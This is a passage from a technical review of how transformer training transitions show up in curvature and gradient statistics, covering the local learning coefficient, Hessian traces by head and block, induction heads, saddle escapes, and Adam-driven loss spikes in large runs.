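Wang and colleagues doubted the rank estimates partly because they did not change at the known stage boundaries. That is a weak reason, since the true rank might not change there either. A better reason is that the two thresholds gave different results. Wang and colleagues suggest first testing rank on a model small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly, which would show whether the problem lies in the measure or in its estimation.

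### Boundaries defined by the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed a boundary wherever its slope was close to zero. Every boundary is therefore visible in the LLC by construction, while curvature is being compared with boundaries chosen without it. If they had placed boundaries at turning points in curvature instead, the regression transformer would have had one near step 20,000 that was not visible in the LLC.

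Across five random seeds, the method always found the same five stages in the regression transformer and the same first four in the language model. The language model's last stage split into more parts in three of the five runs. The exact boundaries depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the smoothing and the slope that counts as a plateau. Hoogland and colleagues measured the slope against the logarithm of the step number. This slope equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so the same slow drift can count as a plateau at step 1,000 but not at step 100,000.

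Their reason for using plateaus is an analogy with Bayesian learning. With n examples, Bayesian inference favours the region of parameters with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + LLC × log n.

As n grows, a lower loss becomes more important than a lower LLC. For example, a region whose loss is 0.01 lower and whose LLC is 40 higher becomes preferred at about 43,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, and the LLC is stable before and after it. But the theory concerns a growing data set, not a growing number of training steps. The example also explains only increases in the LLC, whereas the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in the language model and in the third and fourth stages of the regression transformer. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that there is no full theory of these decreases yet.

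A fairer test would date the stages without the LLC and also count the changes in each measure that match no known transition.

### A test on grokking

Studies of grokking avoid the circularity because they can date the transition by held-out accuracy. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks, whose neurons square their input, on modular arithmetic. They found that LLC estimates from the training data tracked the onset of generalization. They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower LLC.

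They also derived the LLC exactly for such networks. Under certain conditions, a network with K neurons, d inputs and p outputs has

LLC = K(d + p − 1)/2.

The LLC is half the number of parameters, minus 1/2 for each neuron, because doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four doesn't change the network's output. For addition modulo 97 with 100 neurons, d is 194, p is 97 and the LLC is 14,500. If the network reaches a solution that needs only 40 distinct neurons, the LLC falls to 5,800 under the same conditions.

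The formula explains why a simpler solution can have a lower LLC, but not when training will reach it. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the optimizer. Their analysis also includes weight decay, which could simplify the network and improve generalization at the same time, so the match in timing does not show that degeneracy causes grokking.

### Tuning and compute

The trace is easier to measure reliably than the LLC. Wang and colleagues found that using fewer samples or random vectors made the trace noisier but otherwise changed it little, whereas the LLC needed careful tuning. LLC estimates diverge if the gradient term is too large, and they don't settle before sampling ends if the steps are too small. If the pull toward the weights being evaluated is too weak, the sampling moves to a better solution. Settings that work late in training can fail earlier.

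The LLC of Wang and colleagues' language model normally starts to decrease at the step 6,500 boundary. When they estimated it on several other types of text, the decrease began at about step 5,500 on some and flattened out on others. They thought the most likely cause was a change in nβ from about 23 to 30, rather than the text. The Hessian trace did not show this boundary, but that is weak evidence against the trace because the LLC's decrease there may depend on nβ.

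Hoogland and colleagues used the same random seed for the noise at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother. Every checkpoint can then share the same sampling error, so a smooth curve may still be inaccurate. Repeating the estimate with different seeds and settings at a few checkpoints on each side of a proposed boundary is a better check than smoothness.

The LLC also takes more computation than the trace. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues used 20 sampling runs of 200 steps each, or 4,000 gradients per checkpoint, and about 200 GPU-hours in total. Wang and colleagues used four runs, or 800 gradients, while their trace estimate took the equivalent of about 100 gradients. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC scales better than the full Hessian, but estimating the trace doesn't require computing the full Hessian either.

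### TRACE and crossing curves

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, make a stronger claim for curvature. TRACE is a set of measurements that combines curvature with changes in a network's internal representations. They trained three transformers with 110,000 to 749,000 parameters on 25,000 artificial sentences with known grammatical and semantic roles. Their curvature score is

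score = Hessian trace / √(effective rank),

where the effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total. With a trace of 100, the score is 100 if all the curvature lies in one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over 100 directions. They estimated it from the largest eigenvalues, so it contains little information about the bulk.

In all three models, the curvature score rose and then fell, while the intrinsic dimension of the hidden representations (roughly, the number of independent ways they vary) rose and then levelled off. Aljaafari and colleagues interpret the point where the two curves cross as a transition from memorization to abstraction. The curves crossed at about step 5,000 in the largest model and after step 30,000 in the smallest. The pattern remained when they removed the feed-forward layers or left only one attention head per layer.

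However, the crossing point has no fixed meaning, because curvature and dimension have different units. Measuring the loss in bits instead of nats multiplies the curvature score by 1.44. If the score halves every 1,000 steps while the dimension stays constant, this change delays the crossing by about 530 steps in the same network.

The other evidence for a transition at this point is limited. Aljaafari and colleagues trained classifiers called probes to recognize semantic roles in the final network's representations, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. In the largest model, the probes' confidence changed around the crossing. But low confidence at an earlier checkpoint could mean that the network represented the roles differently, rather than that it hadn't learned them yet. The model's outputs on these roles had already become more accurate and stabilized early in training.

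The medium-sized model also had regular spikes in curvature, which Aljaafari and colleagues attribute to repeated reorganization. Regular spikes would also be expected if training repeatedly crossed the stability limit and recovered. They report no runs with other learning rates, which could help distinguish the two explanations, and they describe their results as correlations. The comparison would be more informative if they dated the transition from the probes alone, without using the curvature curve.

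## Locating a change in a transformer's layers and heads

Induction heads are a small part of a transformer, so a statistic for the whole network may barely move when they form. To find where a change happened, researchers can calculate the same statistics for individual layers, attention heads or weight matrices. Each part has its own normal level of curvature, which can drift for reasons unrelated to learning.

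### Restricting a statistic to one block

A block is any chosen group of parameters. The Hessian restricted to a block contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to only the parameters in that block. These are the entries of the full Hessian whose row and column both belong to the block.

The block traces add up to the trace of the whole Hessian, and squared gradient norms and gradient variances add up in the same way. The noise scale of the whole network is an average of the blocks' noise scales, weighted by their squared gradient norms, so a block with a small gradient hardly affects it. An estimate of the noise scale from the normalization layers leaves out the attention heads.

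Suppose a network's Hessian trace is 10,000 and one head contributes 50 of it. If the head's trace doubles while it learns a new task, the total rises by only 0.5%. An estimate of the total with a typical error of 2%, or 200, is too noisy to detect this, and reducing the error to 25 would take 64 times as many random vectors. Even then, a 1% fall in the rest of the trace would hide the rise. An estimate for the head alone would clearly show the increase from 50 to 100, even with an error of 10%.

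According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a simplified two-layer transformer needs to learn only three effective parameters to form an induction head. Each parameter sets the strength of one path through the circuit.

A single random vector v can give a rough estimate of every block's trace if we multiply v and Hv entry by entry and sum the products within each block. This takes no extra Hessian-vector products, but the estimates are noisier than those computed separately for each block, because each block's part of Hv includes contributions from all the other blocks, which cancel only on average.

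Measuring blocks separately also leaves out the curvature that links them. The loss ½(a + b)² has curvature 1 along both a and b, but its sharpness is 2, along the direction that changes both equally. An induction circuit spans two layers, so it makes sense to measure its heads together as well as separately.

### Why blocks differ in curvature

In an attention head, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value matrix determines what information it takes from them. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of a single attention layer with squared-error loss. Its Gauss-Newton term grows with the square of the token embeddings' magnitude in the value block, but with the sixth power in the query and key blocks. Doubling the embeddings could make the value block 4 times larger and the query block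 64 times larger.

In a one-block GPT-2 model trained on digit addition, the Hessian's value block grew with the square of the embedding scale, and its query block grew with the fifth power, the rate the theory predicts for the query block's residual term. When the researchers normalized the embeddings before the attention layer, as many transformers do, both blocks shrank slightly as the embeddings grew. Normalization therefore removes most of this dependence on scale, though other differences between the blocks remain.

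The value block has no residual term because the layer's output is linear in the value weights. Negative curvature within the layer must therefore involve the query or key weights, at least if nothing nonlinear follows the layer.

The query block's curvature also depends on the key weights. Doubling the key weights and halving the query weights leaves the attention pattern unchanged, but multiplies the query block's curvature by four and divides the key block's by four. A change in one block's curvature is therefore weak evidence that the head attends to something new.

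A head can also lose curvature by becoming more selective. If it divides its attention between two tokens in proportions p and 1 − p, the query block's Gauss-Newton term is proportional to (p(1 − p))². As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls about 640-fold.

*Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied larger models and found that the Hessian spectra of whole transformers looked much like those of convolutional networks. However, the spectra of individual blocks were similar across the layers of a convolutional network but very different across the blocks of a transformer. The average distance between block spectra at initialization was about 0.1 in the convolutional networks, 53 in BERT and 83 in GPT-2. The paper calls this measure the Jensen–Shannon distance, which normally cannot exceed 1, so only the ranking of these figures is meaningful.

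For a pretrained GPT-2 on a fine-tuning task, the distance between block spectra was only 19. The different data may explain part of the decrease, but Zhang and colleagues also saw block spectra become more alike while training a vision transformer. A block's share of the total curvature can therefore change over a run without an abrupt transition.

Differences in scale can also make the whole spectrum misleading. Suppose one block has eigenvalues from 1 to 10 and another from 100 to 1,000. Within each block, the largest eigenvalue is ten times the smallest, but over the whole network the ratio is 1,000. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) proves that, for quadratic losses, gradient descent slows down as the overall ratio grows, while Adam's speed depends on the largest ratio within a block. The second block also dominates both the trace and the sharpness, so these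 measures could easily miss a transition that doubles the first block's curvature.

### The order of the blocks

Mingze Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, found a consistent order among types of block in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. By "sharpness" they mean the average Fisher trace per parameter, not the largest eigenvalue. They estimate it as

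B × ‖g‖² / number of parameters in the block,

where g is the block's gradient on a batch of B examples, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. From lowest to highest, the order was

1. embeddings
2. query and key matrices
3. feed-forward layers
4. value and output matrices
5. normalization layers.

The order of block types by curvature appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and lasted for the rest of the run. Curvature showed no clear trend across layers, so a block's type predicts its typical curvature better than its depth does.

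Ranking groups of parameters by average Hessian trace per parameter can give a different order from ranking them by total trace. A 12-layer transformer of width 768 typically has about 19,000 scaling parameters in its normalization layers and 57 million feed-forward weights. The scaling parameters would contribute more to the total trace than the feed-forward weights only if their average were more than about 3,000 times higher.

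This order appears early, which complicates the search for induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models. The two sets of models had different training data and settings, so the steps are not directly comparable, but both changes come very early. A one-layer model would be a good control because it cannot form the two-layer induction circuit. If the same order appears at the same time in a one-layer model, induction heads are not needed to explain it.

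Shifts later in training can come from the optimizer. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a record of one language model's training, shows the norms of the query and key matrices growing until somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens, when weight decay begins to outweigh the gradient's contribution. The curvature for these matrices may change at that point even if no head has learned anything new. The norms stop growing in layers at all depths, whereas a new circuit would more likely affect a few heads.

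Dividing each block's curvature by its own value at an earlier checkpoint removes permanent differences in scale between blocks. Plotting the weight norms alongside this ratio helps identify changes caused by weight decay.

### Hessian traces of single heads

Testing whether a head's curvature signals its formation requires a separate measure of when the head formed. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) calculates a score for the head at each checkpoint, much like the prefix-matching score of Olsson and colleagues. The head forms between the checkpoints where this score rises quickly.

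Wang and colleagues measured the Hessian trace for each of the 16 heads in their two-layer language model. They compared the traces with composition scores, which measure how strongly one head's output feeds into another, and with the heads' behaviour. For example, "multigram" heads predict common sequences of tokens.

| Heads | Hessian trace during training |
|---|---|
| First layer, previous-token | Long plateau, ending when composition with the induction heads is strongest |
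| First layer, multigram | Shared peak around step 6,500 or 8,500 |
| First layer, current-token | Different magnitude from the others; its plateau ends near a spike in its composition score |
| Second layer, multigram | Mostly similar shapes |
| Second layer, induction | One resembles the multigram heads; the other peaks later |

The traces partly separated the types of head, but not well enough to identify induction heads. They were also unstable. The trace for one induction head had two peaks, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the second was a separate change, the end of a plateau or noise. On computer code, where induction is especially useful, the traces were even noisier and the results were inconclusive.

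The LLCs of single heads were more informative. Wang and colleagues estimated each head's LLC by perturbing only that head's weights during sampling. An algorithm that grouped heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training found the same types of head as an analysis of the heads' behaviour. Second-layer heads with a higher final LLC also tended to have memorized more multigrams.

Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of each of the two induction heads on code, and the curves suggested that the heads had formed several thousand steps apart. To check this, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the model still benefited from context. The other head's contribution appeared at about the time its LLC curve had suggested.

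The Hessian traces did not show this order. The trace peaked later for the head that formed first. This is the best evidence that the LLC locates changes better than the trace does, because the ablations, which use neither measure, show when each head formed. However, the evidence comes mainly from one small model without feed-forward layers.

A peak in a head's curvature may also mean that the head is ceasing to perform a task. Both previous-token heads initially predicted common sequences. The prediction of "ago" in phrases like "years ago" moved from a first-layer head to a second-layer head during training. If a task moves between heads, the curvature of both can change while the network's predictions stay nearly the same.

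Ablations at several checkpoints can detect when a layer's role changes. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output while leaving the second layer's attention patterns and values intact. At the end of training, this barely reduced accuracy, which was still 99.98%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads' direct effect had helped lower the loss. The first layer thus went from making predictions itself to supplying information to the second layer.

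### Escaping a saddle point

A circuit that needs two parts can produce a distinctive pattern in the Hessian. Suppose a and b are the strengths of two heads and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The prediction improves only if both heads work, so each strength has zero gradient when the other is zero. The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The table shows training that starts near this point, with a and b equal throughout.

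| a and b | Loss | Gradient norm | Curvature of each head alone | Curvature when both grow together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.09 | −0.73 |
| 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The negative curvature is present before the loss falls and disappears partway through the fall. It is not visible in either head alone or in the trace, which is never negative. At a learning rate of 0.01, a and b initially grow by about 1% per step, so starting them ten times closer to zero delays the transition by about 230 steps.

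In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari (2026) found a similar pattern in a small transformer that learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text. All lines had the same width, so the network had to track the number of characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a related study of a language model, had found an attention head that compares the current character count with the line width to detect when the line is about to end.

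In Chaudhari's network, the representations of successive character counts became arranged in order along a curve as the network began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the part of the representation that contained the count had no effect early in training, but harmed performance more and more as the curve formed. This shows when the transition happened without using Hessian curvature.

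During the transition, the attention weights changed along only a few directions (a low-rank update), and a direction of negative curvature appeared temporarily. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition, as in the two-head example. These results are consistent with an escape from a saddle point.

Neither low-rank weight updates nor negative curvature is specific to the formation of a new circuit. Abbe, Bengio, Susskind and colleagues (2023) found that the rank of the difference between a transformer's trained and initial weights can increase step by step, and proved this for diagonal weight matrices and small initial weights. Low-rank updates may therefore accompany many kinds of gradual learning. Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout language-model pretraining, so negative curvature alone does not indicate a transition.

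A more specific test is whether the weights move along the direction of negative curvature during the transition. Another is to change the initialization and check whether the negative curvature disappears later whenever the transition comes later. Chaudhari's result also gives a practical reason to check the lowest eigenvalue, since sharpness and the trace can both miss it. Theory had already linked this eigenvalue to the start of learning.

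### Gradient norms by layer

No published study appears to have tracked gradient norms layer by layer while induction heads form. The closest evidence is in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025), which trained small transformers on random sequences, each with its own statistical rules. The networks first predicted all symbols equally often, then learned to use each symbol's frequency in the sequence, then the preceding symbol, and later longer histories.

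Between these steps, the loss stayed on long plateaus where the gradient norm was low, and the norm spiked when the loss dropped. Varre and colleagues explain the plateaus with a proof for a simplified transformer. When the network makes the best possible predictions from the symbols it currently uses, its remaining errors average out in the gradient, which approaches zero as the sequences and weights grow. There is therefore little signal in the gradient that a longer history would help.

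These results link gradient spikes to the acquisition of a new ability, but not to a particular layer. The spike also comes too late to be a useful warning. In the two-head example, the gradient peaks after the loss has fallen by more than half.

Changes in per-layer gradients can also accompany training failures. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) tracks these gradients as training collapses in deep transformers, and *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that gradients in certain layers shrink before a loss spike.

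Comparing one-layer and two-layer models trained on the same data would help distinguish between these possibilities. If induction heads cause a gradient spike, the spike should be concentrated in the previous-token and induction heads of the two-layer model, coincide with the rise in their attention scores, and be absent from the one-layer model.

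## Loss spikes and warning signs in the optimizer's state

Gradients can also change sharply because of the optimizer. Adam, which most large training runs use in some form, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these can fall out of date and cause a loss spike. Researchers can use the same averages during training to look for signs of a coming spike and to roughly estimate curvature, without computing extra gradients.

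### What Adam stores

For each parameter, Adam keeps a running mean m of the gradient g and a running mean v of its square:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β₁ is usually 0.9, and β₂ is usually 0.999, though many language models use a β₂ of 0.95. With β₂ = 0.999, v mainly reflects the last 1,000 steps, and with β₂ = 0.95, it mainly reflects the last 20. The means m and v start at zero, so at step t Adam divides m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct for the missing history.

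Four statistics follow from these numbers:

- **Update size**, m/√v. This is 1 for a constant gradient and typically about 0.23 if the gradient's sign varies at random between steps. A rise towards 1 across a layer means that successive gradients agree.
- **Ratio of current to stored gradients**, the square root of the average of g²/v over a layer. It stays near 1 while v is up to date and rises well above 1 when gradients suddenly grow.
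- **Alignment**, the cosine between g and m. It is positive for steady progress and negative for oscillation, but only if m comes from before the current step. In a perfect oscillation, the cosine is −1 with the old m and +1 with the updated one.
- **Sensitivity**, for which v serves as an approximate diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

### Using v as a Fisher diagonal

The Fisher entry for a parameter is the average of its squared per-example gradients, whereas v averages the squares of batch means. If a parameter's per-example gradients have mean 0 and variance 1, its Fisher entry is 1. With batches of 1,000, v is about 0.001, and multiplying it by the batch size recovers the Fisher entry. For a second parameter with mean 0.1 and the same variance, the Fisher entry is 1.01, but v is 0.011, which becomes 11 after rescaling. The two parameters are almost equally sensitive, but their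 rescaled values of v differ elevenfold. The rescaled v therefore rises when the gradients of different examples agree more, even if the Fisher entry hardly changes.

The running average also mixes in gradients from older parameters. Bias correction matters early in a run and after any restart that discards the optimizer's state. With β₂ = 0.999, an uncorrected v reaches only 10% of its eventual value after 100 steps. Finally, v uses the true labels instead of the network's own predictions.

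In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) tested whether these errors matter in practice by replacing the Fisher diagonal with v in six settings, including merging models, pruning weights and learning tasks in sequence. They compared v with the common version of the Fisher diagonal that uses true labels. Performance with v was slightly worse for pruning, better for one merging method and similar elsewhere. It was always better than that of a method without Fisher information. Computing the Fisher diagonal took between 2.5 seconds and 14 hours, while loading v took at most a second.

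The scale and memory of v affected accuracy when Li and colleagues trained a network on ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes in turn. Accuracy was 76.0% with the Fisher diagonal, 75.3% with a rescaled v, and 61.5% without rescaling. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, which shortens v's memory, gave 72.8%. A longer memory produced a better estimate, but it makes it harder to tell when a change happened. All the tests used v from the end of training, so they support using it to rank parameters but not to date transitions.

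### How a spike develops

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* describes a cycle of five stages:

1. The loss falls normally.
2. Gradients shrink in some layers and v decays, so the effective steps grow.
3. Preconditioned sharpness passes the stability limit. The parameters oscillate and gradients grow, but v keeps falling because old values dominate it. The loss jumps.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v, which shortens the steps.
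5. Preconditioned sharpness falls below the limit, and the loss comes down again.

The lag appears in a one-parameter example with loss L = ½θ², η = 0.01, β₂ = 0.999 and no momentum. The gradient is θ, and the curvature is 1 everywhere. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v, so training is stable only while √v is above 0.005. Suppose √v has just fallen to 0.005 and the gradient has shrunk to 0.00001.

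| Steps after reaching the limit | Size of gradient | √v | Factor by which the next step changes the gradient's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00500 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.00488 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.0013 | 0.00476 | 1.10 |
| 113 | 0.0049 | 0.00474 | 1.11 |
| 131 | 0.0203 | 0.00502 | 0.99 |

For 113 steps, v keeps falling while the gradient grows almost 500-fold, because v rises only when the squared gradient exceeds it. Even then, v rises slowly, because each new squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001. The gradient has to reach about four times √v before training becomes stable again at step 131. By then, the loss is about four million times its starting value, although the curvature has not changed.

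A lower β₂ helps because v follows a shrinking gradient more closely, so a gap this wide is less likely. Large gradients also correct v faster, since at β₂ = 0.95 each new squared gradient has a weight of 0.05.

The researchers saw the same lag in a run on this loss with momentum and β₂ = 0.99. Preconditioned sharpness passed its limit at step 782, but v did not begin to recover until step 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, they saw only small oscillations. These results show that a spike can occur without the loss becoming sharper, which an earlier explanation had proposed as the cause. In a real network, both causes can operate together.

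### Curvature along the gradient

Preconditioned sharpness can stay near or above its limit without a spike, because the parameters may barely be moving along the sharpest direction. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* therefore proposes the curvature along the current gradient as a predictor:

predictor = gᵀĤg / ‖g‖²,

where Ĥ is the preconditioned Hessian, with a correction for momentum that sets the limit at 2/η. It takes one Hessian-vector product, so it is more expensive than statistics read directly from m and v.

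In a small network trained with Adam, preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten points, but the loss spiked only seven times, each time when the predictor was also above the limit. In another network, preconditioned sharpness passed the limit at epoch 179, and the predictor passed it at epoch 184, when the spike began. Raising ε to 0.1 at that point prevented the spike. This supports the proposed cause, because a larger ε limits the effective step even when v is tiny.

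Mini-batch noise made the predictor less reliable in a transformer with 10 million parameters. The researchers then used the lowest of its values at the previous, current and next steps, which matched all seven spikes. This version can't give a warning at the current step because it depends on the next one. For plain gradient descent, the predictor is also the same as critical sharpness, so it only shows whether the next step is likely to raise the loss. It is better at confirming that a spike has begun than at forecasting one.

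The largest model tested was a language model with 187 million parameters. Its loss spiked several times with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with lower values. The researchers examined the curvature around one representative spike, where the predictor again exceeded the limit. At this size, the evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of β₂ than for the predictor's accuracy.

### Rival explanations

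Outdated averages can also cause spikes without a gradual build-up of oscillation. If a layer's gradients have been small for a long time and suddenly grow, v is too low and the update is too large. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) studied this in CLIP models, which learn to match images with text, by tracking the ratio of current to stored gradients in the layer that first processes the image. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in this ratio. The probability of a loss spike following a jump by chance was 1%. The ratio in other transformer layers did not predict loss spikes.

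Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates, and lowering β₂ enough eliminated them. A lower β₂ may help because it limits g/√v more tightly. The newest term in v is (1 − β₂)g², so, apart from bias correction, g/√v cannot exceed 1/√(1 − β₂), which is about 32 for β₂ = 0.999 and 4.5 for β₂ = 0.95. Dividing the learning rate by the ratio whenever it exceeded 1 also removed the instability, and gave better accuracy than clipping the gradients.

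Training can also fail when attention logits, the scores that determine how much a head attends to each token, grow so large that each token attends to only one other token. The logits are products of queries and keys, so doubling both makes them four times larger. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced this problem in small models by raising the learning rate. Normalizing the queries and keys prevented it and allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3. They also extrapolated logit growth across model sizes and correctly predicted that a larger model would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01.

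The output logits, from which the model calculates its token probabilities, can also drift to very negative values. A small penalty on this drift fixed the problem, as did weight decay in the larger models. But Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, not sudden spikes. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites a study in which logits grew abnormally during GPT training without producing the abrupt spikes seen in grokking. Logit growth is therefore a useful warning of instability, but weak evidence that a short spike is coming.

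*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) attributes Adam's instability to correlated updates. If gradients at successive steps are independent, the updates in a layer form a bell-shaped distribution around zero. If they are correlated, the updates cluster around one positive and one negative value. With β₁ = 0.9, the size of a typical update can then grow from 0.23 to nearly 1, making the whole step about four times longer. The step may also point in a direction almost unrelated to the one that lowers the loss.

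Both kinds of distribution appeared in language-model runs with β₂ = 0.95. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no explosive spikes, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion had prominent spikes, though the loss recovered from most of them within about a dozen steps. The batch size and learning rate also differed between these runs, so they don't isolate the effect of model size. The correlation could be an early part of the instability rather than its cause.

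Bad data alone rarely explains a loss spike. Molybog and colleagues recount that Google restarted training of its PaLM model about 100 steps before a spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. The spike did not return, even when Google later trained the model on the skipped batches. The data had caused a spike only in combination with the state of the run at that moment.

No single explanation has been shown to account for loss spikes in large training runs. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists as an open problem whether these spikes are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from one low-loss region to another.

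### Measurements from large runs

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, has unusually complete records of loss spikes. Its developers measured how far the loss at each step was from its recent median, in units of typical fluctuation. A spike began when the loss was more than five units above the median and ended once it had stayed less than two units above it for three steps.

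All the models used β₂ = 0.95, yet spikes occurred in every run. The largest model had 154 spikes on the path that led to the final model and another 222 in stretches of training that the developers later discarded. In the first of its two training phases, half of the spikes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer. A low β₂ evidently does not eliminate spikes, though a memory of about 20 steps makes the long lag in the example above less likely.

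Two of the smaller models, with 3.7 and 36 billion parameters, saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, but the first had 225 spikes on its final path and the second had 30. Their architectures differed, so something about the model must matter as well as the data. Checking whether their spikes fell at the same steps would show whether particular batches contributed.

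In the 375-billion-parameter run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The developers resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again. A restart from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike. If these attempts used the same batches, the different outcome came from the state of the parameters and optimizer. But four later attempts from step 199,500 also passed without a spike, so the same checkpoint did not always lead to one.

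The gradient norm gave very little warning of loss spikes in this run. A rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but values from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction. The developers caution that the rise in those ten steps may already be part of the spike. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model, found that spikes in gradient norm and in loss were both more frequent in the first half of training, but this doesn't show which comes first.

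Experiments that change β₂ give clearer evidence of what causes spikes. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) produced spikes in a well-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter transformer by raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999. Simulations with a separate quadratic model for each layer could predict from a checkpoint whether a configuration would lead to spikes. They did not reproduce some of the jumps and dips in the real run, so the quadratic account remains incomplete at this scale.

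Spikes can also follow planned changes in training. *COPUS* (2026) reports brief spikes when the batch size and learning rate increased together, and attributes them to v still reflecting the old gradients. That explanation is doubtful, because larger batches give less noisy gradients, so v should fall after the change, which would make the steps even longer. The higher learning rate alone may explain these spikes.

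### How spikes differ from transitions

Most of the spikes in these records reversed within a few steps, unlike transitions, which last. In one longer case, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The developers restarted training from about 2,550 steps earlier, and the new run passed the same stretch without a spike, so the spike was not a necessary stage of training.

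When the loss returns to its value before a spike, that doesn't prove the network's behaviour has recovered too. The 3.7-billion-parameter model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on one knowledge benchmark and 15 on a mathematics benchmark with no loss spike, then recovered by the next evaluation. Researchers therefore need to compare the same behaviours before a spike and well after it, at more than one checkpoint.

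Spikes also differ from transitions in how they depend on the optimizer. Lowering β₂ or the learning rate often makes spikes rarer. In *K2-Horizon*, 91% of the spikes in the one run with a gradually falling learning rate came in the first 40% of training, compared with 43–67% in the runs with a constant peak rate. That run also had the smallest model, so the schedule may not fully explain the difference. Changing these settings may make a transition come earlier or later, but if the transition reflects something the network learns from the data, it should still occur in runs without the spike.

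Whether a change reverses is not a perfect test on its own, because some lasting changes are failures. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes upward jumps in training loss that did not reverse. Lowering β₂ and moving the normalization layers prevented these jumps.

A spike can also coincide with better generalization. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* reports four outcomes of spikes in a small transformer trained on 1,800 sequences: the test loss fell rapidly, the test loss stopped improving, the spike had little lasting effect, or training never recovered. The curvature predictor exceeded its limit in all four cases, so it detects the instability but not whether the network has improved. Repeating the run from just before a spike with a lower β₂ would show whether the test loss also falls without the spike.

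## Testing whether a shift is a real transition

A shift in curvature or gradient statistics can come from the optimizer, the data or chance, so researchers need to rule these out before treating it as a sign of a transition. The following steps do this, starting with those that take the least compute:

1. Choose one batch for measuring the statistic and use it at every checkpoint. Differences between checkpoints then cannot come from the choice of data.
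2. Date the transition by behaviour, using a threshold fixed in advance, before looking at the statistic. This rules out picking a date because it fits.
3. Plot sharpness as a fraction of its stability limit. If the shift disappears, the learning rate explains it.
4. Go back to a checkpoint before the shift and continue training at half, the same and double the learning rate. This separates shifts that follow the learning rate from shifts that follow learning.
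5. Check that behaviour is still different well after the loss has recovered, which rules out a loss spike.
6. Repeat the run with other random seeds, which rules out an accident of one run.
7. Run controls that do not undergo the transition. These rule out changes that happen in any training run.
8. Where possible, intervene on the suspected cause to find out whether it is a by-product.

### Dating the transition and finding the limit

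The definition of a transition can decide whether a signal counts as early. In one task from *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, small transformers predict how deeply nested each parenthesis in a sequence is. At the highest learning rate, held-out accuracy crossed 98%, up or down, more than 80 times. One run first reached 98% at step 900 but did not hold it for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. Its commutator defect also began to grow at step 900. That growth came 11,000 steps before the transition if accuracy must hold for three evaluations, but gave no advance warning if reaching 98% once is enough.

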